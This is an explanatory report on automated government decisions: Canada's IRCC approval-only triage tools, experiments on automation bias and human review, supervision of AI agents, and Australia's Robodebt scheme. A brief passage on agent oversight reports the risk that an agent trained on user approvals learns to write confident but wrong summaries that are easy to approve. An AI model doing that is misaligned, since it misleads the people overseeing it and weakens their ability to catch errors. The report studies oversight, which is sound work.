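Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more of these assessments than any other federal body. The 2023 form mentioned above covers two tools for people already in Canada who want to extend a work permit or get one after graduating. Both tools rely on rules written by staff and contain no machine learning.

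The tools first sort applications by complexity. If an application is routine, they can find the applicant eligible without a human in the loop and record this in the case system. An officer then checks whether anything makes the applicant inadmissible, such as a security concern, and makes the final decision on the permit. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The tools cannot find anyone ineligible or recommend a refusal.

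The form gave the tools 52 points on an older scale, which put them at Level II. IRCC answered that the stakes of these decisions were very high, but that the tools would have "little to no impact" on applicants' rights, health or economic interests because they only ever approve applications.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows the same arrangement for visitor visas and for couples applying for permanent residence. But two systems make some final approvals without an officer. One handles emergency travel from Ukraine, and the other issues the electronic travel authorisations that many visitors need to fly to Canada. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, and repeats that no tool refuses anyone or recommends refusal.

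The main benefit of this rule, as in Sompo's handling of insurance claims, is that the organisation that chose to automate usually bears the loss from a wrong approval. The government can also look for such mistakes in its own files, without relying on applicants to notice and contest them.

That reasoning depends on approvals being harmless to everyone else, but approving an unsafe drug could kill patients. A mistaken approval can also hurt the person who receives it. If the department pays the heating allowance to someone who isn't entitled to it, it may demand the money back a year later, after the claimant has spent it, and the resulting debt can do more harm than a refusal.

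Software can also deny people something without formally refusing it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one Employment Insurance project describe a machine learning model that sorted a backlog of benefit recalculations into increases, decreases and no change. The programme could then close the files in the "no change" group. If the model put a claimant who was owed an increase into that group, closing the file would cost that person money, much as a refusal would.

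### The slow queue

An applicant whom the software does not approve must wait for an officer. Those who get streamlined processing include certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). A first-time visitor with an equally good case may not qualify. IRCC argues that everyone gains because automation frees officers to work on the harder files.

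Whether everyone gains depends on how the department uses the time it saves. Suppose 1,000 applications arrive each week and each takes an officer 30 minutes, for a total of 500 hours. A tool then cuts the work on 600 routine files to 10 minutes each. Those files now take 100 hours and the other 400 still take 200, so the weekly total falls to 300 hours. If the department keeps all its officers, they have 200 hours a week to clear the backlog, and people in the slow queue get an answer sooner than they would have without the tool.

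If it cuts staff time to 300 hours, the backlog stays the same size. If officers do the quick files first, the backlog will soon consist only of complex cases. Those applicants may wait longer than before automation, because the delay is no longer spread across everyone.

A longer wait can do as much harm as a refusal when the applicant has a deadline. An employer who needs a worker in June may have hired someone else by September. In November 2025, when IRCC published its assessment of a new tool for approving study permit extensions, Immigration News Canada reported an average wait of 162 days for those extensions. Students whose applications the tool approves might avoid much of that wait. Nobody would have to give a reason to those who still waited, because the directive requires individual explanations for denials and regulatory action but not for delays.

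The harm is greatest when there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model for distributing humanitarian aid under much the same rule as IRCC's. The software may build a queue for people to review but may not reject anyone. If the budget is fixed, the money can run out before reviewers reach the end of the queue, and the remaining households get nothing. Nowak has so far trained the model only on data from an invented population.

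Being in the slow queue could also make an officer suspicious of an application. IRCC trains its officers not to let the sorting influence them, and tells them in the work permit manual that the categories do not indicate risk. But officers see each file's result on a spreadsheet, which IRCC says presents it neutrally.

IRCC's quality checks on the work permit tools compare the tools' positive findings with what officers would have decided. This can catch wrong approvals, but not eligible people whom the tools needlessly sent to the slow queue. To find those people, IRCC could track how many slow-queue applicants officers eventually approve. If they approve 97% of those from one country and 60% of those from another, the rules are probably too cautious about the first group. IRCC could also publish waiting times for both queues before and after it introduces a tool.

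### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems, and they have an interest in staying below Level III because Level III requires a human decision-maker and approval from the top of the department. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an older online version of the form, let teams use it as many times as they needed. Repeated use helps a team improve its design, but also allows it to try different answers until it gets the level it wants. If a team doesn't know an answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has not investigated a risk can therefore score lower than one that investigated it and found a problem.

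The work permit form shows how much the answers depend on how the questions are interpreted. IRCC answered no when asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", which added no points. Elsewhere on the form, it wrote that the rules may not be disclosed to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. The answer is correct if the question is about commercial secrecy, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know the rules.

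All seven assessments that IRCC had published by late 2023 came out at Level II, according to its answer to a member of Parliament, *Q-1772* (2023). They covered systems as different as visitor visa sorting, refugee sponsorship and fraud trend analysis. This doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the scores, since the rule against automated refusals keeps the risk down and officers still make the final decision in most of these programmes. But the questionnaire did little to distinguish between the systems.

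Peer review is supposed to provide an outside check. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, reviewed a tool that handles work permits under a youth exchange programme. Its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* explains that the ministry's data scientists worked from documents supplied by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). This let them find flaws in the design, but they would have had more trouble finding a problem that IRCC had not written down.

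Some systems have no assessment. The electronic travel authorisation, one of the two systems that can approve people without an officer, never had one because it predates the requirement. IRCC also lists several sorting tools as not needing an assessment, including those for study permits and seasonal farm workers, because it says they neither make nor recommend a decision. That is hard to reconcile with the Government of Canada's guide, under which a system may be in scope if its rules are based on officials' experience and judgement and it assists at any point in the decision. Exempting a tool that only spreads work evenly among officers is reasonable, but a tool that determines who waits should have an assessment.

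*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from AIGS Canada, a non-profit that works on AI safety, called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. The government has accepted some criticism of this kind. In 2023 it widened the directive's scope and added rules on bias testing and explanation. In 2025 it issued guidance on peer review and put more detailed questions on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's form, which earlier had only 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. Departments still answer the questions themselves, but by late November 2025 the government had also published a first version of a register of its AI systems, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice one that has no assessment.

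The sanctions remain vague. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure it considered appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 proposal dropped that section, although the government's general rules on compliance would presumably still have applied. In 2023 IRCC told Parliament that nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach. The directive provides no compensation for applicants. If an officer refuses a work permit, the applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but an applicant in the slow queue has no decision to challenge yet and would have to complain about the delay instead.

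## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Canada's rules on automated decisions require a person to make the most serious ones, and the EU's AI Act requires overseers who can notice a high-risk system's mistakes. Both rules depend on people catching those mistakes. Some of the early experiments tested this in simulated cockpits.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the plane's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only the flight instruments did better than those who also had the computer.

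Students with the computer made two kinds of error. They made errors of omission when they missed a problem because the computer hadn't pointed it out, and errors of commission when they followed a wrong recommendation even though the instruments contradicted it. A loan officer makes an omission error by overlooking a second salary that the software failed to flag, and a commission error by confirming a refusal when the payslips in the file show the applicant can pay. However, the students weren't trained pilots, and loan officers weigh different evidence from the readings on an instrument panel.

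In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, because a warning to distrust the computer's recommendations doesn't help when it makes none. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This casts some doubt on the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a remote biometric match. However, the Act requires them to confirm it separately, while members of a crew can influence each other.

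Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and varied how accountable they were for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this afterwards, and careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared. An organisation that audits its reviewers by asking why they approved something should therefore be cautious about the answers.

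Green and Chen (2019) recruited several hundred people online to predict the risk of releasing particular defendants before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also misjudged how accurate they and the score had been. The score tended to raise their predictions of risk for black defendants and lower them for white ones, so adding a person introduced a new bias. The participants were members of the public, and judges might do better.

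Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the experiments, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because they remembered a recent national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits.

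### Whether the pair beats the better partner

An organisation considering full automation needs to know whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Many experiments compare the pair only with an unaided person, which is an easier standard to meet.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made both comparisons by pooling the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They began with 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. They expressed each effect as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

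People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (*g*) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Wilson and colleagues point out that pairing people with AI improved performance where the AI was no better than the people, and reduced it where the AI was better. Pairs also did better at creating content than at making decisions. MIT Sloan likewise lists creative tasks, and tasks that humans do better than AI, as the most promising for joint work. Loans, benefits and visas all involve decisions, so the average for creative work doesn't show how well pairs would handle them.

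Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but people paired with newer systems still do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, pooled 1,955 effects and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by a *g* of 0.53. The pair scored −0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone, compared with −0.23 in 2024. The margin of error for the new figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the 2024 figure, so this doesn't show that pairing has become worse. Only 171 of the effects came with a test of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether the person added anything to the machine.

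These averages are a poor guide to any particular office, because nearly 94% of the variation in the second comparison reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The baseline is also demanding. It uses the higher of two measured scores, which will sometimes be high by luck, and an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better.

### Why a better machine is harder to improve

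A person reviewing a model's decisions can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the model alone. Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 benefit claims correctly, while an official working alone decides 800 correctly. If the official reviews the model's decisions, corrects 40 of its mistakes and wrongly reverses 60 of its correct decisions, the two together get 880 right. A study that compared this result only with the official working alone would report a big improvement, but the department would have got 20 more claims right by using the model without review.

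Review raises accuracy only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. In the symbols of the override-rate formula, that means

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 10% of the model's decisions are wrong (*p*) and the official corrects 40% of those (*d*), the official reduces the total number of errors only if they reverse less than 4.4% of the correct decisions (*f*). If the model improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the limit falls to 0.4%. An official who works just as carefully as before can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them.

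Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong approval, a reviewer who corrects 40 wrong refusals and creates 60 wrong approvals does far more good than harm. The review rule from the discussion of Singapore's 2020 framework accounts for this by putting a value on each loss. Researchers who want to inform such a rule should report each kind of error separately.

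### Evidence from doctors

Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model since overtaken by much stronger ones. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. But the researchers had written its prompts carefully, so their skill may explain part of its lead.

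Doctors also follow bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

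That last figure is a share of the errors that remained, not of all the scans, and it doesn't show that the AI did harm. Suppose a group of clinicians makes 200 errors unaided and 110 with AI, and 50 of those 110 happen because they followed wrong advice. Automation bias then accounts for 45.5% of the remaining errors, though the AI has reduced the total by 90. Bauer treats the result as a failure of the alertness to automation bias that Article 14 requires. The result is evidence that putting a qualified person in charge doesn't remove the bias, but a hospital would also need the total number of errors to decide whether to keep the system.

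### Approving an agent's requests

In most of these experiments, a person judged one recommendation at a time. Someone supervising an AI agent may have to judge dozens of connected actions while trying to get their own work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts.

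One problem they describe is approval fatigue, which IMDA also warns about. Another is that people rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. As with a low override rate, the cause could be tired users or mostly sensible requests from the agent.

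Mitchell and colleagues also worry about lost skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, but must still take over when something unusual happens. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall is large enough to take seriously, though this wasn't a randomised trial and the patients or workload may also have changed.

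Poor review can also make later systems worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a confident but wrong summary rewards the agent for writing it. The agent may then learn to write summaries that are easy to approve, making mistakes even harder for the next tired user to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens.

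One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A reply is that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. This reply is persuasive for rare errors, because a user who sees one serious failure in a thousand requests has little to learn from. People probably will adapt to frequent, visible errors, such as code that won't run.

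### Why incident counts don't settle the matter

Records of real incidents may not offer better evidence than experiments on volunteers. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. Half of the 1,901 belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing.

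Allmendinger and colleagues also had a language model classify each incident by the human's role between the system's action and the harm: in, over or out of the loop, or using the system as a tool. They do not report how the incidents divide among these categories, so their study doesn't show whether a person was usually present.

Even a full breakdown would not show which arrangement is safest, because nobody knows how many decisions were made under each. Suppose a database contains ten incidents from systems without a human reviewer and five from systems with one. If the unreviewed systems made a billion decisions and the reviewed ones a million, the reviewed systems had 500 times as many incidents per decision. This wouldn't prove that reviewers cause harm, since organisations tend to give people the most dangerous cases.

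The count also omits cases where review worked. When an official stops a wrongful refusal, usually no one is harmed and journalists have nothing to report. The study's categories don't distinguish nominal review from real review, because a person who approves each case without reading it still counts as a human in the loop.

The databases depend on media coverage, and they define an incident differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor puts events that might have led to harm in a separate category, hazards. The paper treats the totals as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. The 1,901 incidents are a narrower sample. All involve companies that file with the US securities regulator, and five technology and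 car companies account for 76% of them. Government agencies don't file there, so the sample offers little evidence about officials who sign benefit refusals.

Incident reports are still useful for showing how a particular safeguard failed and for deciding what to test. To estimate a rate, an organisation would have to log all its decisions, including those nobody complained about, and have someone re-examine a random sample.

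### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green drew a political conclusion from the experiments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Oversight policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person supervises them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the supervising.
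3. So the policies fail to prevent much of the harm.
4. They nonetheless make the algorithms look safe, which helps agencies to adopt systems that they ought to reject.
5. When a system causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the supervisor.

Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, thinks that policies requiring human review let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". Suppose a welfare department buys a model that often misreads irregular earnings. The department requires a caseworker to approve every decision and gives each caseworker 200 cases a day. A claimant who is wrongly refused benefits sees the caseworker's name on the letter, although a senior official chose the model and set the quota.

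Legal scholars call someone in this caseworker's position a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs blame without having control. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the power to halt AI systems, traces the term to Elish and Hwang, who studied accountability in automated aviation. The article also cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who warn that designers have a reason to keep a person in the loop even if that person cannot intervene effectively.

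The second step of Green's argument is too strong if it covers every task. People improved on the machine in tasks where they were already the better judges, and an official who can telephone a claimant may have information that the model lacks. The fourth step is about how agencies behave, so experiments on reviewers can't establish it. A researcher would have to find out whether agencies would have rejected the same systems without a promise of human review. The fifth step seems well founded as a warning about incentives, but whether blaming the reviewer works depends on the forum, since a court or inquiry can look beyond the person who signed to whoever set the quota.

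Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before using the algorithm. The public could then examine the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. In the welfare example, the department would have to test caseworkers at 200 cases a day, and it would probably find that they miss most of the errors. Canada's directive also requires a published assessment beforehand, but it treats a human decision-maker as a safeguard at Levels III and IV without requiring evidence that people catch that system's errors.

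A serious difficulty with Green's proposal is that officials working without an algorithm rarely have to pass such a test. In the meta-analyses, people with AI usually did better than people alone. An agency that can't show that its reviewers improve on the algorithm would be barred from using it, and claimants may be left with unaided officials who make more mistakes than the algorithm does, with or without a reviewer. The proposal works better if the agency also has to measure its existing process. It could then compare officials alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, and would have to defend its choice, even if it changed nothing.

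Testing costs money, and a small agency can't run an experiment for every piece of software. It could match the effort to the possible harm, as Canada does with peer review. A tool that suggests appointment times needs very little evidence, while one that stops a family's income should need a lot.

### What reviewers offer besides accuracy

People may want a human reviewer even if review doesn't reduce the number of errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should state the person's role before requiring a person to be involved. *The Law of Stop* summarises the roles they identify, which include correcting errors, keeping the system going when something fails, justifying decisions, respecting the dignity of the people affected, and being accountable. Experiments that score answers as right or wrong mostly measure error correction.

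A woman's heating allowance might stop because a database shows a second income in her household. She can take her case to an official, so somebody hears it even if she loses. If the income belongs to a former partner who has moved out, the official can explain the rule and correct the record so that the mistake doesn't recur next month. If the income is hers but all of it goes on a child's medical care, the official may have discretion to make an exception that the software cannot consider.

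This is the best reply to Green, because it doesn't depend on reviewers being more accurate than the machine on average. A legal system might reasonably accept a slightly higher error rate in return for a hearing. It could also require a human to make some decisions, such as taking a child into care, whatever the error rates are.

The reply doesn't justify relying on review by a caseworker with 200 cases a day, who has no time to hear anyone. It also doesn't always require a person before the decision. If the department can quickly restore the allowance and pay the arrears, it could offer the hearing afterwards, provided the claimant can easily reach someone with the power to change the result. If the decision would leave her without heating in January, the hearing should come first. Accountability is also a separate job from review. The senior official who authorised the system can answer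 for its errors, and can explain better than the caseworker why it was used.

An agency that defends human review on these grounds should test whether the review provides those benefits. It could measure how many claimants who ask for a person get to speak to one, how often new information from a claimant changes the result, and how long it takes to correct a database.

### Conditions for effective review

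Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence. How much depends on the case, so a department should time some careful reviews before it sets a quota. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer as cases become more complicated. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Regular practice without the AI can help preserve skill, though it takes up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

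Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. A loan officer who sees only the model's summary of a payslip can't tell if the model misread it. It also helps if officers record their own view before they see the recommendation, since people tend to stay close to an answer they have been given.

A drawback of this is that people who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice. Moes and colleagues (1999) found that 67% of college students chose to ignore an automated aid in an experiment of this kind. One solution is to send disagreements to a second reviewer who sees the evidence but doesn't know which answer came from the machine. This amounts to deciding the case twice, so an organisation might reserve it for severe decisions and a random sample of the rest.

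Authority means that reviewers can reverse a decision without suffering for it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from an approval either. For example, a salesperson on commission shouldn't check whether a loan is affordable.

Formal authority may not be enough to make a reviewer stop a bad decision. *The Law of Stop* cites aviation research on unstable approaches, in which a plane coming in to land is, for example, too fast or off course. Pilots are trained, authorised and explicitly instructed to abandon the landing and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The airline industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. An organisation could similarly block a decision automatically when, say, two income records disagree, instead of relying on a busy officer to stop it.

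Someone has to test the reviewers with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries". The test should also include correct decisions, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It also needs enough planted errors to give a reliable estimate. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Pooling results across a team gives a more precise figure for the team, though it can hide one person who catches almost nothing.

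The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, including omissions. A test made up of obvious typing errors is weak evidence of whether an officer would notice a missing salary. Frequent tests may also keep reviewers more alert, so an organisation that stops testing can't assume they will keep catching errors at the same rate. Testing is also a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to spot the tests if their pay depends on the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

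If reviewers still miss most of the errors after such changes, the organisation should judge the risk of harm from errors as if the system were running without them. It can add automatic checks, restrict the system to decisions that are easy to reverse, or stop using it for that purpose. It may still have good reasons to keep the reviewers for the hearings they provide.

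## Australia's Robodebt: automated welfare debts and the officials who answered for them

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink offices, ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The software worked as its designers intended, but its method was unlawful. Most experiments on human reviewers instead use software that follows a sound method and gets some cases wrong.

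### How an average became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department got from one to the other:

1. It took a person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. It divided that income equally among the year's fortnights.
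3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person did not show this, it demanded repayment.

Suppose Maya earns $2,000 a fortnight from July, when the Australian tax year starts, until December. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

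Maya's income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that basis, her benefit should have been $450 lower in each of the 13 fortnights, so the software calculates a debt of $5,850, though she owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee if someone failed to supply income details without a reasonable excuse, which would bring Maya's total to $6,435.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Ben is on benefits all year and conceals $2,600 that he earned in a single fortnight. He wasn't entitled to any benefit that fortnight, but his average over the year is only $100 a fortnight, so the software finds no debt. The scheme therefore fails the tracking test of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven both by raising debts that people don't owe and by missing debts that they do.

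Maya's situation was not unusual. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes people earn the same amount all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

Robodebt was fully automated, at least in the online phase that began in 2016, but it did not use machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the finding of the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during that phase. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it kept applying the same rules until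 a person changed them.

The rule was so simple that anyone could have predicted Maya's false debt with pencil and paper. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore does not apply, because it depends on machines whose errors nobody could foresee.

### The officers whom the software replaced

The department had compared its records with the tax office's since 1991 but had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2023).

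A compliance officer asked the person for payslips. If these didn't arrive or didn't settle the matter, the officer generally used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every possible way to find the actual income. They also noted that an average could make a debt too large or too small.

The online system removed the officer's inquiries. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that the job of finding old pay records moved almost entirely to the recipient, and that the last resort became the default when records were missing. The department had not warned people to keep their payslips, yet the system could request details from up to six financial years earlier. Some employers had become impossible to contact. Many people were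 no longer on benefits and had no reason to keep their address up to date, so they never saw the first letter. Robodebt treated a recipient's silence as grounds for a debt, whereas IMDA's guidance would have an AI agent wait for an answer.

The new system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. If one assessment in ten were wrong, the number of people affected would rise from 2,000 a year to 78,300. The error rate was also likely to rise, because officers had started with the strongest cases, while the new system pursued nearly every mismatch, including much weaker ones.

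Meers and her colleagues worked on an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government. In 2017 they considered the debts accurate, given the information the department had. Maya's debt is accurate only in that the arithmetic is correct. They added that the system would produce an accurate debt only if the person was "ready, willing and able" to enter the right data. It emerged later that a senior official had misled the Ombudsman.

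### The money

Most of the figures below come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. The number of people sharing the new compensation comes from AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Amounts are in Australian dollars.

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | At least $1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
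| Money recovered from them | About $751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, 2021 | About $112 million | People who had paid averaged debts |
| New settlement, agreed in 2025 | Up to $548.5 million | About 125,000 |

Other counts are higher. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the Royal Commission's figures of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with $1.751 billion to be repaid or written off.

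Unlike Maya, some people with unlawful debts had been overpaid, and when the department recalculated their debts properly, they owed at least as much as it had taken. The department still had no right to take the money based on an average.

The government cancelled the averaged debts and refunded what it had collected. The 2021 settlement was in addition to these refunds, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes it as interest for certain class action members, with legal costs included. The new settlement provides up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and $60 million for administration. A company that helped fund the litigation receives $35 million of the compensation. If the 125,000 people receive all the rest, they will get an average of about $3,500 each.

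People who repaid money can receive a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what the department had taken, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, where payments are capped at $20,000 for distress and similar harm and $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed payments.

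The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It ended up returning the money it had collected through the scheme and agreeing to pay up to $660.5 million in settlements, on top of what it spent running the scheme.

The state can refund a wrongly claimed debt with interest, but that doesn't undo all the harm. People went without food, and Beach refers to many documented cases in which someone's death was connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement covers people close to the deceased if the death caused them a recognised psychiatric illness.

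### Warnings and rulings

Lawyers in a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. By March a Cabinet committee had received a version with no mention of averaging and a statement that the way officials assessed income would not change. The committee approved it.

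The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, knew of the earlier warning and should have asked why it had disappeared. In its view, he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask.

People who challenged their debts could win at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own and rejected income averaging many times. Carney, then a member of the tribunal, made some of those rulings in 2017. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept the loss and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant first-level rulings and making sure senior officials saw cases that raised important legal questions.

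The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme, and in April 2017 concluded that it complied with the law. The department paused the online system during the inquiry to fix problems, then resumed using it.

The scheme lasted until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's own senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November. Later that month, the Federal Court made orders against a debt calculated this way, in a case brought by a recipient called Amato. According to Carney, the scheme was illegal because the law required actual fortnightly income, the department had shifted the burden of proof onto recipients, and an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

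The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made public thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not had in 2021. Members of the class used them to argue that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. To commit it, an official must act unlawfully, know or not care that the act is unlawful, and know that it will probably harm people or be recklessly indifferent to that risk. Beach thought that misfeasance would be hard to prove, but that the case became stronger from 2017, when the problems were apparent. He had little doubt that the state would have been liable for its officials' conduct if the lawyers had proved misfeasance.

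### What happened to individuals

The state pays the compensation, so the cost falls on taxpayers, including the people who received the false debts. The parties settled before a trial, and no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. Eleven months later, the NACC declined to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). The NACC's watchdog, the Inspector, examined that refusal and identified the main issue as what the Commissioner did after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six (*Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals*,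 2024).

An investigation without the Commissioner began in April 2025, and its results came out on 11 March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced findings of serious corrupt conduct against two officials:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission.
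- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. This is consistent with the Royal Commission's criticism of him, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

Neither official will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that important admissions made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Requiring witnesses to answer an inquiry's questions may reveal more of the truth, but prosecutors may then be unable to use their answers.

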